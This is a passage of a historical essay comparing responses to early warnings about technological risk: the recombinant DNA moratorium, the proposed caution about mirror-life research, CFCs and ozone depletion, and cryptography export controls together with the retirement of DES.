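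By late 1977 scientists had completed more than 250 studies with recombinant DNA and seen no sign of harm to people or the environment. They were also learning that bacteria exchange genes in nature, so some of the combinations they had thought unprecedented had probably occurred naturally. They also discovered that animal genes contain stretches that bacteria cannot edit out, which makes it hard for a bacterium to produce an animal protein by accident. Berg changed his mind that year and opposed new federal legislation.

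None of this tested Pollack's fear directly, but a group at NIH under Malcolm Martin and Wallace Rowe did, using polyoma, a virus that infects mice and causes tumours in rodents. They put the virus's DNA into weakened *E. coli* and checked whether mice that ate the bacteria or were injected with them became infected. The results, published in *Science* in 1979, were mostly reassuring. Live bacteria carrying the viral DNA in a plasmid did not infect the mice. Some other preparations did when injected, notably a bacterial virus carrying two copies of the polyoma DNA joined end to end, but much less readily than polyoma itself.

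The historian Susan Wright has criticized the design of this experiment. She found a transcript of the 1976 meeting at which NIH's advisers planned it, and a column in Grist sets out her case. A tougher bacterium would have given a more demanding test, but one adviser said that using known pathogens would take them "politically in the wrong direction". Another called the exercise "molecular politics, not molecular biology". The column's claim that no major journal published the disturbing results is overstated, since *Science* reported the infections. Wright's criticism of the design is stronger, because an experiment with weakened bacteria can show that they are safe but reveals little about hardier ones. But most laboratories used K-12, so the experiment did address the most common case.

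NIH relaxed the rules in stages. It revised them in December 1978, lowered the containment requirements twice in 1980, and in July 1981 exempted most work with E. coli K-12, the host in about 80% of all studies. That year David Baltimore, who had helped to organize Asilomar, proposed making the remaining rules voluntary. In February 1982 the committee voted 17 to 3 to keep the guidelines mandatory for institutions that received NIH money, but in a much weaker form.

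### Success, false alarm or reasonable bet

Grace distinguishes whether the problem was real from whether the risk was real. Recombinant DNA research proved fairly safe, so the problem was not real, at least for accidents. The risk could still have been real, in that a careful person with the knowledge of 1975 would have given disaster a large enough chance to justify precautions. Many who urged caution never thought disaster likely. Their forecasts were less accurate than those of colleagues who put the chance even lower, but the absence of a disaster doesn't refute a forecast that gave it a small chance.

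A precaution is worth taking if the harm it guards against, multiplied by the reduction in its probability, is greater than the harm the precaution itself does. Suppose an epidemic from a laboratory would have been a thousand times as harmful as the delay to research. The precautions were then justified if they lowered the chance of an epidemic by more than one in a thousand. Nobody in 1975 could estimate that chance precisely enough to show whether they did.

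The bioethicist LeRoy Walters, who served three terms on NIH's advisory committee, estimates in his foreword to Fredrickson's memoir that the whole episode delayed research by two or three years at most. The moratorium accounted for only seven months of that. Walters blames much of the delay on the 1976 guidelines, which had no clear procedure for revision, so any proposal to loosen a rule looked like an attempt to break it. By 1979 Maxine Singer, who had co-signed the Gordon Conference letter, was complaining that the rules were being relaxed too slowly.

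Grace finds that scientists still disagree about whether their predecessors should have known better. She tentatively sides with those who acted, mainly because most of the relevant scientists thought the concern deserved action. Their judgment carries some weight because they were delaying experiments they badly wanted to do. But they also hoped to keep Congress from regulating them, which gave them a reason to look careful whatever they thought of the danger. Hindsight also tends to make Pollack's fears seem sillier than they did in 1971, because we now know that no epidemic followed.

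It is less clear that the precautions would have worked against a real danger. Grace gives an example in which a dangerous organism escapes about once a month and better procedures halve the chance. They would halve the harm if the organism caused a brief stomach ache, but if a single escape would devastate civilization, they would delay the disaster by about a month. The scientists' readiness to defer a few experiments also doesn't show that they would have given up the whole field.

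The warning was therefore a false alarm, but the decision to act on it still looks like a reasonable bet. The decision risked little, and NIH could undo most of it as evidence arrived, which made it the kind of reversible choice Collingridge recommended. The episode also had a lasting benefit, because it forced newcomers to learn basic laboratory safety. In 1981, Congress's Office of Technology Assessment found the early fears ill-founded but would not call the techniques "totally without risk", according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Promise and challenge of genetics*.

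### A small circle and a narrow agenda

Critics objected more to who had exercised the caution than to the caution itself. Berg drew up the final invitation list for Asilomar himself, and nearly all the scientists on it stood to gain from the research going ahead. The group Science for the People argued in an open letter to the meeting, signed by biologists, that molecular biologists could not wisely regulate the field alone. It asked for the moratorium to continue until the public had a say. The participants never formally discussed the letter.

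Even those present had limited influence. The organizers did not want to hold votes on their statement, and when a vote was held, Cohen protested that he could not support something without seeing its wording. The organizers edited the text further afterwards. Boyer and Cohen later said that the atmosphere had made people afraid to disagree. Pollack, Berg and others noticed that scientists tended to think their own experiments safe and other people's dangerous, which made them poorly suited to writing their own rules.

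The organizers also left out biological weapons and the genetic engineering of human beings. Baltimore and Berg defend this by saying that the conference succeeded because it stuck to scientific questions that scientists could hope to agree on. The historian Sheldon Krimsky objects that it considered only experiments the participants wanted to do, and so ignored commercial uses and misuse. Both are probably right, since the narrow agenda made agreement possible in three and a half days but left the deliberate uses of the technology for others to deal with. In June 1982 NIH's committee decided against adding a ban on weapons work to its guidelines, reasoning that the 1972 treaty on biological weapons already covered it. Baltimore told Grace that natural germs still make better weapons than engineered ones, which suggests that the omission had done little damage by 2015, though that does not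 make it a good precedent.

### Why a pause was possible

The field was small in 1974, and its leaders knew one another. Several who called for the moratorium were among the most admired biologists of their generation, so a younger scientist who ignored them would have taken a considerable professional risk. It was also much easier to ask scientists to postpone specific, imminent experiments for some months than to ask them for an open-ended promise.

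NIH funding mattered more to the guidelines than to the moratorium. Nobody enforced the moratorium, so its success must have come from social pressure and worry about the risks. The guidelines had to last for years, and it helped that laboratories could lose their grants for breaking them. In 1980 Martin Cline, of the University of California, Los Angeles, tried recombinant DNA on two patients abroad without permission, and NIH restricted his funding in response.

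There was little commercial interest in recombinant DNA when scientists agreed on precautions. Berg thinks the later prospect of profitable products ended interest in banning the research, and the astronomer Martin Rees suspects that a similar consensus would be harder to reach today because the field is larger and competition fiercer. Industry has also overtaken the federal government in funding American health research. Walters reports that industry spent $6.2 billion and the government $6.8 billion in 1986, compared with $18.6 billion and $13.4 billion in 1995. Still, companies in the 1970s followed the guidelines at least as carefully as universities did, since they had money for safety equipment and a lot to lose from an accident. Commercial interest seems to make it harder to agree to halt research, but it does not make safety rules impossible.

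### The warning about mirror-image bacteria

Biologists recently warned about mirror bacteria, which provide a second case to compare with these conditions. Many biological molecules come in only one of two mirror-image forms, like a left or right hand. Natural proteins, for example, consist almost entirely of left-handed amino acids. A mirror bacterium would be a living cell with all its key molecules reversed. Immune systems recognize germs largely by the shape of their molecules, so they might fail to detect it, and the viruses and microbes that prey on bacteria might be unable to attack it.

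In December 2024 an international group of scientists, 38 according to CNRS Le journal's *Alerte à la biologie miroir*, set out this danger in *Science*, drawing on a longer technical report. Their main concern, as summarized in the National Academies' *Mirror Image Biology* (2026), was that mirror bacteria could evade immune defences and cause disease in people, other animals and plants. Like Berg, some were giving up their own plans. Several had worked towards mirror life before deciding against it, according to The Biologist's *Danger in the mirror*, which adds that the group believed nobody was still trying to make mirror bacteria.

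Precaution over mirror life has come at an earlier stage than precaution over recombinant DNA did in 1974, when the worrying experiments were ready to run. The Congressional Research Service (2025) cites the technical report's assessment that creating mirror life is impossible with current technology and would take large investments of time and money. In November 2026, *Scientists Fear 'Mirror Life' Could End Humanity* (Nield, 2026) still described mirror organisms as hypothetical and reported a possible way to detect them.

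Several of the conditions for a pause are present. Few laboratories could attempt the work, respected scientists in the field oppose it, and they would lose little by giving it up now. Public money has also been important, including two grants worth nearly $4 million in total that the US National Science Foundation awarded in 2019 for work aimed at synthetic mirror cells. But no single funder has the influence over this field that NIH had over American biology, and the European Union and China have shown interest in the research.

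Commercial uses are harder to regulate, because the useful products are mirror molecules and the danger lies in mirror cells. Individual mirror molecules may make good medicines, partly because the body is slow to break them down. In a brief, the United Nations' Scientific Advisory Board rates the risks of the molecules as low and those of self-replicating mirror life as extraordinarily high. Regulators therefore have to draw a line somewhere between a mirror protein and a mirror bacterium. Ireland (2026), in *'Mirror life is a very, very bad idea'*, reports that preventing mirror life is proving harder than the wide agreement against it suggests.

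Biologists in the 1970s could also do cautious experiments, using weakened bacteria behind airlocks, and then relax the rules based on what they learned. Researchers today can test how immune cells respond to mirror molecules, but they cannot test a whole mirror bacterium without first making one. This strengthens the case for stopping early, but it also makes a mistaken warning harder to correct.

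Institutions have responded to concerns about mirror bacteria mostly with meetings and advice. The University of Manchester, the Institut Pasteur in Paris and the US National Academies all held discussions. In October 2025 the Carnegie Endowment proposed an international code of conduct and voluntary commitments by scientists and funders not to create mirror bacteria, as a step towards government action. The World Health Organization published a set of questions and answers on 5 February 2026. ECOticias' *Scientists warn about synthetic bacteria that could threaten life* (2026) describes the document as accepting that catastrophic harm is plausible. Kalra, Crawford and colleagues (2026), in *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life*, urge American policymakers to start work on legislation and treaties now because these take so long.

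None of these steps is binding. The RAND Forecasting Initiative is asking forecasters, in *Will government agencies in the U.S., EU or UK classify mirror biology*, whether any of those governments will bring the research under formal oversight by the end of 2030. NIH had guidelines tied to its grants within two years of the July 1974 moratorium letter. Two years after the December 2024 warning, the main restraints on making mirror bacteria are still scientists' own decisions and the difficulty of the work.

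## Prediction, detection and proof: ozone depletion, 1974 to 1990

Evidence about the ozone layer grew more reassuring between 1979 and 1984, as evidence about recombinant DNA had through the late 1970s, but only the reassurance about DNA proved right. Ozone is a form of oxygen with three atoms in each molecule instead of two. A small amount of it high in the atmosphere absorbs most of the sun's harmful ultraviolet light, which burns skin and can cause cancer. In 1974 two chemists warned that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases used in many spray cans and refrigerators, would destroy some of this ozone.

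*Predicting* a harm means working out from a mechanism that it will happen. *Detecting* it means measuring it happening, and *proving its cause* means ruling out other explanations for the measurements. Scientists predicted ozone depletion in 1974, detected it in 1985 and proved its cause in 1987. The United States banned most CFC sprays seven years before anyone reported the ozone hole, and governments signed the main treaty while specialists were still arguing about what had caused the hole. Short histories often describe a simpler sequence, in which scientists found the hole, blamed CFCs and then persuaded governments to ban them.

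### How one chlorine atom destroys thousands of ozone molecules

Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland, of the University of California, Irvine, started from the property that made CFCs so useful, which is that they react with almost nothing. Rain does not wash them out of the air and the sea absorbs very little. Molina and Rowland calculated that they would last 40 to 150 years, long enough to drift up into the stratosphere, where the ozone is. At heights of 20 to 40 kilometres they meet a kind of ultraviolet light that never reaches the ground, and it breaks a chlorine atom off the molecule. Two reactions follow:

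1. Cl + O₃ → ClO + O₂. The chlorine atom takes one oxygen atom from an ozone molecule and leaves ordinary oxygen behind.
2. ClO + O → Cl + O₂. The new molecule, chlorine monoxide, meets a loose oxygen atom and gives up its own.

The chlorine atom comes out unchanged and can destroy more ozone. According to lecture notes from Columbia University, each chlorine atom destroys about 10,000 ozone molecules. The chain stops for a while when the chlorine takes a hydrogen atom from methane and becomes hydrogen chloride, which doesn't attack ozone. Chlorine monoxide can also combine with nitrogen dioxide to form chlorine nitrate, which also doesn't attack ozone. Chemists call these two compounds reservoirs. The damage CFCs do depends heavily on how much of the chlorine is in reservoirs.

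In their paper, published in *Nature* in June 1974, Molina and Rowland estimated that if emissions stayed constant, the concentration of CFCs would eventually rise to between 10 and 30 times its level at the time. They noted that they had considered only reactions between gases, because scientists knew essentially nothing about how chlorine might react on the surfaces of particles in the stratosphere. The worst ozone losses turned out to start on these surfaces.

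### A ban based on a prediction

According to *The evolution of policy responses to stratospheric ozone depletion*, ozone had already become a political subject in the United States in the early 1970s, during the debate over supersonic airliners. American agencies therefore moved quickly on spray cans, although nobody had measured any loss of ozone. In 1976, according to Resources' *Aerosol Sprays*, the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) confirmed that it would phase out non-essential uses under its control, and in November the Consumer Product Safety Commission accepted a petition to ban the sprays in products such as household cleaners. The United States banned the non-essential use of CFCs as aerosol propellants in 1978, four years after the first warning.

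The ban was easy to accept because other propellants existed and many Americans had already stopped buying the sprays. It did not cover refrigerators and air conditioners, for which manufacturers had no ready substitute. Most European countries and Japan were more cautious. The European Community settled for a voluntary limit on CFC production in 1979, according to *Ozone and CFC's*, a chronology from the University of Leicester.

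In 1977 Congress also amended the Clean Air Act to require the EPA to report on ozone research every two years. Lucy Deane's factory inspectors had lacked the time to keep investigating asbestos. The preface to the National Research Council's *Causes and Effects of Stratospheric Ozone Reduction* (1982) explains that the EPA turned to the Council, the working arm of the National Academy of Sciences, for an assessment. The Council had already written several reports on the subject, and its forecasts of the eventual ozone loss kept changing.

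| Year of report | Forecast of eventual ozone loss from CFCs |
|---|---|
| 1976 | 7.5% |
| 1979 | 16.5% |
| 1982 | 5 to 9% |
| 1984 | 2 to 4% |

The first two figures come from Jacobs's *New assessments of ozone depletion* (1980), and the last two from *Ozone less endangered*, a column in The Christian Science Monitor of 1 March 1984. The models behind such forecasts included 150 or more reactions among perhaps 50 chemicals, and nobody had measured some of the reaction rates, even in a laboratory. Jacobs noted that a British government report had already described the significance of the forecasts as doubtful. That criticism was sound, but it applied as much to the later low forecasts as to the high ones.

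The Monitor's columnist concluded that the United States had acted "more out of fear than foresight" and that governments should not be hasty in banning a useful product. Anyone who trusted the latest forecast could reasonably have agreed, though the column also quoted the Council's own 1982 warning that there might be "surprises in this area". A NASA satellite had already recorded one the previous October, a large hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica, but the agency had not yet processed the data.

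### The hole over Halley

The British Antarctic Survey had measured ozone since the 1950s at Halley, a research station on the Antarctic coast. UKRI's *The story behind the discovery of the ozone hole* tells how Jonathan Shanklin, who worked on the records, found that ozone in the southern spring had been falling since the late 1970s. By 1984 the layer over Halley was about two-thirds as thick as in earlier decades. Shanklin thought at first that this might be peculiar to Antarctica and "only of scientific interest".

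Farman, Gardiner and Shanklin published the result in *Large losses of total ozone in Antarctica reveal seasonal ClOx/NOx interaction* on 16 May 1985 and explained why the forecasts had missed it. Recent assessments relied on one-dimensional models for a latitude of 30° north, and scientists often accepted the results by default as estimates for the whole globe. A one-dimensional model treats the atmosphere as a single column of air, and a column at 30° north, roughly the latitude of Cairo, never goes through a polar winter.

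The models had also affected what people thought worth looking for. Bhartia and McPeters (2018), in *The discovery of the Antarctic Ozone Hole*, recall that specialists expected total ozone to fall by only about 1% a decade, with the first signs at a height of about 40 kilometres, where there is little ozone to lose. An international panel had judged NASA's satellite instruments, which had degraded in orbit, unfit to monitor changes that small.

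### What NASA did with the low readings

According to a popular account, NASA's computers rejected very low ozone readings as errors, and NASA scientists found the hole in their old records only after the British reported it. Time's *The Heat Is On* gave this account, and statisticians repeated it as a lesson about throwing away outliers. One statistician, Friedrich Pukelsheim, tried to trace its source and printed NASA's answer in *Robustness of Statistical Gossip and the Antarctic Ozone Hole* (1990).

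Richard McPeters, the head of NASA's ozone processing team, replied that the software had never thrown any data away. It flagged readings below 180 Dobson units as doubtful and kept them. (At ground-level pressure, 180 Dobson units of ozone would form a layer 1.8 millimetres thick.) Nobody had reliably measured so little ozone before 1983.

Processing ran about nine months late, so the team did not reach the data for October 1983 until the middle of 1984. (McPeters's letter gives July, while Bhartia and McPeters give June.) The team noticed the jump in flagged readings within hours and soon ruled out a fault in the satellite. They then checked the readings against the ground station at the South Pole, which had reported a normal 300 units. That figure was wrong because the station's operators had measured at the wrong wavelengths, but NASA did not know that. Halley's measurements could have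 shown which readings were right, but the British did not send them to the international archive.

When South Pole data for October 1984 finally agreed with the satellite data, the team submitted an abstract that December for a conference in Prague the following August. Farman's group published between the submission and the conference. McPeters traced the myth to a colleague who had not been working on the ozone data and gave a wrong answer on the American television programme *NOVA*.

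The team had a reputation to protect, so its account deserves some suspicion. The best evidence for it is the abstract, which the climate scientist Gavin Schmidt made available in *What did NASA know? and when did they know it?* (2017). In an interview that a reader quoted under Schmidt's article, Farman complained that NASA would spend millions on launching an instrument but not pay one person to look at the results. People at NASA did look at them, but the backlog partly justified his complaint.

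The popular story leaves out another missed chance. On 10 October 1983 Shanklin wrote to NASA's centre at Wallops Island, Virginia, to ask whether satellites could confirm readings of around 200 units. Wallops worked with balloons and rockets, while NASA's Goddard centre ran the satellite instruments. Someone passed the letter to a colleague at Wallops, and there is no record that it went further. Shigeru Chubachi had also found unusually low ozone at the Japanese station Syowa in 1982, but he reported it at a conference and few people noticed.

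Three groups had evidence of the hole, and at least two of them wanted confirmation that another group could have given. Nineteen months passed between Shanklin's letter in October 1983 and the *Nature* paper in May 1985. Schmidt attributes the delay more to poor communication than to blind trust in software. He doubts that the delay made much difference to the treaty, because enough people were measuring Antarctic ozone that somebody would have reported the hole soon.

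### Two treaties and one discovery

Governments adopted the Vienna Convention for the Protection of the Ozone Layer on 22 March 1985, eight weeks before Farman's paper on the ozone hole. By then the negotiators were on their fifth revised draft, and a United Nations working group had existed since 1981. Summaries sometimes get this order wrong. AI Impacts' collection of warning signs, for example, lists the Convention as a result of the hole's discovery.

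UNEP's *Vienna Convention for the Protection of the Ozone Layer* (1985) set no limits on CFCs. Countries promised only to cooperate on research, share information and take "appropriate measures". They had hoped to attach a protocol on CFCs but could not agree on one, partly because each side preferred the rules it already had. The United States wanted others to ban aerosols, while the European Community wanted a cap on production. Delegates at the same meeting passed a resolution calling for more talks and a conference to adopt a protocol, "if possible in 1987". The plan for what became the Montreal Protocol, including its date, therefore existed before the ozone hole was publicly known.

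Governments signed the Protocol on 16 September 1987, and it took effect on 1 January 1989. The original text, in the UK Treaty Series' *Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1990), contains these main rules:

| Subject | Rule |
|---|---|
| CFC consumption | No more than in 1986 from mid-1989, 80% of that level from July 1993 and 50% from July 1998 |
| Halons, used in fire extinguishers | A freeze at the 1986 level, starting about three years after the treaty took effect |
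| Trade | A ban on importing these chemicals from countries outside the treaty, within a year of its taking effect |
| Developing countries | A ten-year delay for those that used less than 0.3 kilograms per person a year |
| Review | Expert assessments from 1990, at least every four years |

The negotiators described these as "precautionary measures", and the preamble does not mention Antarctica. The size of the cut also suggests that they were not responding mainly to the hole. By Molina and Rowland's estimate, even half the emissions of the early 1970s would eventually have raised the concentration of CFCs to between 5 and 15 times its level at the time, so a 50% cut would slow the build-up of chlorine without stopping it. Slowing it made some sense if the expected loss of ozone was gradual and distant, but very little if CFCs had already opened a hole the size of a continent.

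### Proving the cause

Most specialists were not yet sure that CFCs had caused the ozone decline over Antarctica. Farman and colleagues had blamed chlorine, but two other explanations were still credible. One was that air from lower down, which contains little ozone, had started rising into the Antarctic stratosphere. The other was that the active phase of the solar cycle had produced more nitrogen oxides, which also destroy ozone. Farman thought he had ruled out a change in circulation, because winds and temperatures over Halley had stayed the same. Bowman (1986) nonetheless argued from satellite data that such changes had contributed to the decline.

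The chlorine theory had a serious gap. In the weak sunlight of early spring there are few loose oxygen atoms, so the second reaction in Molina and Rowland's cycle hardly runs. Most of the chlorine should also have been in reservoirs. In 1986 Solomon, Garcia and colleagues, in *On the depletion of Antarctic ozone*, proposed that reactions on cloud particles released it. Chemists soon worked out the rest of the sequence:

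1. In the dark of winter, strong winds circle the pole and cut off the air inside. The air becomes so cold that thin clouds of ice and frozen nitric acid form in the stratosphere.
2. On the surface of the cloud particles, the two reservoirs react with each other: HCl + ClONO₂ → Cl₂ + HNO₃. The chlorine gas escapes into the air. The nitric acid stays in the ice, which leaves little nitrogen dioxide to lock the chlorine up again.
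3. When the sun returns in spring, its light splits the chlorine gas into single atoms, and these attack ozone.
4. So much chlorine monoxide builds up that its molecules join in pairs. Sunlight breaks the pairs apart and frees the chlorine, with no need for loose oxygen atoms.

The loss ends later in the spring, when the air warms and ozone from further north flows in.

NASA tested the chlorine theory in August and September 1987 by flying aircraft from southern Chile into the hole. If rising air had caused the loss, there was no reason to expect unusual amounts of chlorine monoxide there. The instruments measured very high levels, and inside the hole ozone was low where chlorine monoxide was high. The best-known flight was on 16 September, the day governments signed the Protocol in Montreal. Schmidt calls the results definitive evidence for the chlorine theory. By 1995, when Jones and Shanklin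 reviewed the evidence in *Continued decline of total ozone over Halley, Antarctica, since 1985*, chlorine from CFCs was the accepted main cause.

### DuPont's change of position

Proof of the cause came too late to influence the Protocol, but it quickly affected the industry. DuPont, the largest producer of CFCs, had long refused to admit there was a problem, according to NJIT's *Stratospheric Ozone Layer Depletion*. It had also promised in the 1970s to stop making them if good evidence showed they were harmful. Early in 1988 three American senators asked DuPont to keep its promise. On 4 March its chairman, Richard Heckert, refused, saying that the science did not show a need for dramatic cuts.

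On 15 March the Ozone Trends Panel, a group of more than 100 scientists organized by NASA, reported that man-made chlorine was mainly responsible for the Antarctic hole. It also found that ozone had fallen by about 2 or 3% since 1969 over the northern latitudes that include most of Europe and the United States. Nine days later DuPont said it would stop producing CFCs altogether.

The panel's report is the most obvious explanation for DuPont's change of position in the three weeks after Heckert's refusal on 4 March. DuPont also had commercial reasons to accept controls, since the Protocol was about to shrink the market for CFCs and would limit its competitors too, but it already had those reasons when Heckert refused.

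Governments moved more slowly, agreeing in London in June 1990 that industrialized countries would phase out CFCs by 2000, with ten more years for developing countries and a fund to help them pay. The revised schedule, which the Marine Mammal Commission reprints in its compendium of treaties, also moved the 50% cut from July 1998 to January 1995.

| | Event | Date |
|---|---|---|
| First warning | Molina and Rowland's paper | June 1974 |
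| Official recognition | American agencies announce the phase-out of non-essential uses | 1976 |
| Binding action in the US | Aerosol ban | 1978 |
| Detection of the hole | Farman's paper | May 1985 |
| Binding action internationally | Montreal Protocol signed | September 1987 |
| Decisive evidence on the cause | Aircraft measurements | August and September 1987 |
| Expert recognition | Ozone Trends Panel | March 1988 |

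The international response took thirteen years, from the first warning in June 1974 to the Montreal Protocol in September 1987. That is longer than the United States took to go from Szilard's first warning to a full bomb programme. But governments agreed to limit CFCs about six months before expert recognition, whereas Britain's asbestos bans came long after it.

### Why governments acted before the proof

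The 1974 prediction led to the negotiations, but the size of the predicted ozone loss does not explain why they continued. The Academy cut its forecast to between 2 and 4% in early 1984, and governments still adopted the Vienna Convention a year later.

The ozone hole's contribution is harder to determine. Bhartia and McPeters think it arguably did not directly influence the signing of the Protocol, though they have no doubt that it later helped the public and policymakers accept the phase-out. It quite possibly influenced the Protocol indirectly, since negotiators could leave the hole out of their calculations and still notice that voters were worried. In March 1985 governments could not agree on any limit, and thirty months later they agreed to halve consumption. In between, on 7 November 1985, the *New York Times* published a satellite map of the hole, and newspapers and magazines around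 the world printed similar maps.

American self-interest explains more of the timing. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein argues in *Of Montreal and Kyoto* that acting on CFCs was worthwhile for the United States even if no other country joined. The Reagan administration generally disliked costly environmental rules, but its cost-benefit analysis favoured limiting CFCs, and it became the main force behind the Montreal Protocol. Sunstein contrasts this with the Kyoto Protocol on greenhouse gases, for which a similar analysis gave a very different result. A country that gains from acting alone does not have to worry much about whether others will cheat, which removes one of the usual obstacles to a treaty.

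The availability of substitutes is only a partial explanation. Spray cans had them in 1978, but for refrigeration in 1987, chemists knew of promising compounds that no company was selling on the scale needed. DuPont had said in 1986 that it could have substitutes ready in about five years if there was a market for them, and regulation created that market. American producers also had a reason to prefer an international rule to a national one, because they had already lost most of their aerosol sales while their European competitors had kept theirs.

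The treaty's design probably mattered more after 1987 than before. The trade rules penalized countries that stayed outside, and the delay for developing countries made joining easier. Under the original text, a two-thirds majority of the parties, representing at least half of their total consumption, could tighten the cuts for everyone without negotiating a new treaty. A larger majority could also cancel the final cut to 50%. Governments could commit before the science was settled because they could later change the commitment in either direction. This flexibility let the parties turn a modest agreement into a phase-out in under three years.

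### Recovery and the damage avoided

The ozone layer is recovering slowly because CFCs stay in the atmosphere for so long. A United Nations scientific assessment completed in 2022 projected that, if countries keep to the treaty, ozone will return to its 1980 level around 2040 over most of the world, around 2045 over the Arctic and around 2066 over Antarctica.

In 2009, scientists at NASA and elsewhere simulated a world without the Protocol. In their model, production of CFCs and similar chemicals grew by 3% a year, and by 2065 about two-thirds of the world's ozone was gone. This is best read as an upper limit on what the treaty prevented, because the scientists assumed that governments would do nothing for decades while the loss got worse. Governments would probably have acted at some point, but by then there would have been much more chlorine in the stratosphere and no quick way to remove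 it.

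## Slow action on an agreed danger: cryptography, 1976 to 2026

Governments limited CFCs before specialists had agreed on what caused the ozone hole. In cryptography, the mathematics of keeping information secret and proving who sent it, people tend to keep using a weak method for years after specialists and officials have agreed that it is weak and a better one is available. The *replacement lag* is the time it takes to replace the old systems after experts agree.

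Cryptography suits this kind of measurement because attacks have dates and mathematicians can estimate how much computing each one takes. There was also an older dispute, between the 1970s and 2000, in which American officials saw strong cryptography itself as the danger and tried to stop it from spreading.

### Keys, public keys and fingerprints

Encryption scrambles a message using a published procedure, called the algorithm, and a secret number, called the key. Computers store the key as a string of bits, each 0 or 1, so every extra bit doubles the number of possible keys. In ordinary encryption the sender and receiver use the same key, so they must first find a safe way to share it.

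Public-key cryptography solves that problem. Suppose Alice and Bob publicly agree on the numbers 23 and 5. Alice secretly picks 3, works out 5³ = 125 and sends Bob the remainder after dividing by 23, which is 10. Bob secretly picks 7 and sends the remainder of 5⁷, which is 17. Alice then raises 17 to the power 3, Bob raises 10 to the power 7, and both get a remainder of 14, which becomes their key. An eavesdropper has seen 23, 5, 10 and 17, but needs one of the secret powers to work out the key. Finding one takes a minute with numbers this small, but no known method can do it in a practical amount of time on an ordinary computer when the numbers are well chosen and many hundreds of digits long.

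RSA, named after its inventors Rivest, Shamir and Adleman, relies on a different one-way calculation. Multiplying two large prime numbers is easy, but recovering them from the product is very hard. The owner publishes the product and keeps the primes secret. Anyone can then encrypt a message to the owner or check the owner's digital signature, but only someone who knows the primes can decrypt or sign.

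A *hash function* turns a file of any length into a short fingerprint. Software signs the fingerprint instead of the whole file, so an attacker who finds a *collision*, two files with the same fingerprint, can get a signature on a harmless file and attach it to a harmful one.

### How governments lost control of strong cryptography

Until the 1970s, most serious cryptographers worked for governments. In November 1976 Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman of Stanford University published *New Directions in Cryptography*, which described the key exchange that Alice and Bob used above. Mathematicians at GCHQ, the British eavesdropping agency, had found the main ideas of public-key cryptography between 1970 and 1974, but GCHQ kept them secret until 1997.

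The first objection came within eight months. In July 1977 Joseph Meyer, an employee of the American code-breaking agency, the National Security Agency (NSA), warned a professional society of engineers that publishing such papers might violate the law on exporting weapons. He wrote as a private member of the society, and a Senate inquiry found that the agency had not prompted him to write. Hellman still spoke at a conference at Cornell University that October. On legal advice, he presented two students' papers himself so that the students would not bear the risk.

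In 1978 the government put secrecy orders on two patent applications for encryption devices, then lifted both within months after protests. That May, Justice Department lawyers advised that using the export rules to stop scientists from publishing their ideas would be unconstitutional. The NSA's director, Bobby Inman, turned to persuasion, and in the early 1980s researchers began voluntarily sending some papers to the agency before publication. By then, anybody could read how public-key cryptography worked. Gregory Breit had run a similar arrangement for fission papers in 1940, but he started it before the most useful measurements were in print.

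Controls on products lasted longer. American law classed encryption as a munition, and in the early 1990s companies could generally export it only with keys of 40 bits or fewer. In April 1993 the Clinton administration announced the Clipper chip for telephones in the United States. It used a strong 80-bit algorithm designed by the NSA, but two government agencies would each hold half of every chip's key so police with a warrant could listen in. In 1994 Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T, found that users could keep the encryption and defeat the police access, because the chip checked the data that identified its key with only a 16-bit code, and a computer could try all 65,536 possibilities fairly quickly. Few people bought the chip anyway.

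The government relaxed the export rules more gradually. Internet companies wanted strong encryption for online payments, and a federal court ruled in 1996 that source code counts as speech. In 1999 researchers at George Washington University counted 805 encryption products from 35 other countries, so foreign customers did not need American ones. In January 2000 the government allowed companies to export ordinary commercial encryption with keys of any length after a single review.

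Officials therefore understood what public-key cryptography could do before most of the public did, and GCHQ understood it before Diffie and Hellman. But they could not stop it, because the danger came from an idea that anyone with a computer could use, without needing tons of a material like uranium.

They may also have got much of what they wanted. The rules lasted until 23 years after Diffie and Hellman's paper, and for much of that time a good deal of the world's traffic was easy to read, so if the aim was delay, the policy partly worked. But it left weak keys behind. In 2015, fifteen years after the rules ended, researchers found that many web servers still accepted the export-grade encryption those rules had produced, and that an attacker could trick modern browsers into using it.

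Whether strong cryptography deserved to be treated as a danger is a separate question. Police still complain about messages they can't read. But a National Research Council committee, most of whose members had access to classified information, concluded in 1996 that the benefits of widespread cryptography outweighed the drawbacks.

### DES and the arithmetic of key length

The same tension affected the first public encryption standard. IBM designed the Data Encryption Standard (DES) in the 1970s for what is now the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the agency that sets American civilian standards. According to the NSA's declassified history, the NSA helped IBM strengthen the algorithm but tried to get the key shortened from 64 bits to 48, and they settled on 56.

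Diffie and Hellman objected from 1975 that 56 bits were too few. In 1977, the year the standard took effect, they published a design for a machine that would try every key. It would have a million chips, each testing a million keys a second, for a total of 10¹² keys a second. There are 2⁵⁶ possible keys, or about 7.2 × 10¹⁶, so a full search would take about 72,000 seconds, or 20 hours. They estimated the machine would cost $20 million. Officials thought it impractical.

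In 1997 thousands of volunteers found a DES key in about three months by pooling their idle computers. The more decisive demonstration came in July 1998, when the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, built a cracking machine for under $250,000. It tested about 90 billion keys a second and found a test key in 56 hours, after trying roughly a quarter of the possibilities. A machine of that speed shows how much each bit matters:

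| Key length | Where it came from | Time to try every key |
|---|---|---|
| 40 bits | American export limit in the early 1990s | 12 seconds |
| 48 bits | What the NSA wanted for DES | 52 minutes |
| 56 bits | DES | 9 days |
| 64 bits | What IBM started from | 6.5 years |
| 80 bits | Clipper chip | 426,000 years |
| 128 bits | Shortest key in the standard that replaced DES | About 10²⁰ years |

So eight more bits would have protected DES from this particular machine, though not for long, since chips kept getting faster.

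The government passed up several chances to retire DES. In the mid-1980s the NSA said it would stop endorsing the algorithm, but banks had built their payment systems around it and objected, and the government renewed the standard in 1988. NIST began a public competition for a successor in 1997 and published the winner as the Advanced Encryption Standard in 2001. It did not withdraw DES until May 2005, 30 years after the first warning in 1975 and nearly seven years after a machine cracked a DES key in July 1998. The government still allowed Triple DES, which runs the old algorithm three times with different keys, for encrypting data until the end of 2023.

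The 30-year figure makes the officials look worse than they were. They had meant DES to last ten or fifteen years, and no outsider is known to have built a machine to break it in that time, though an intelligence agency may have. The seven years after 1998 are harder to defend, because by then a small charity had decrypted a DES-encrypted message.

### MD5 and SHA-1

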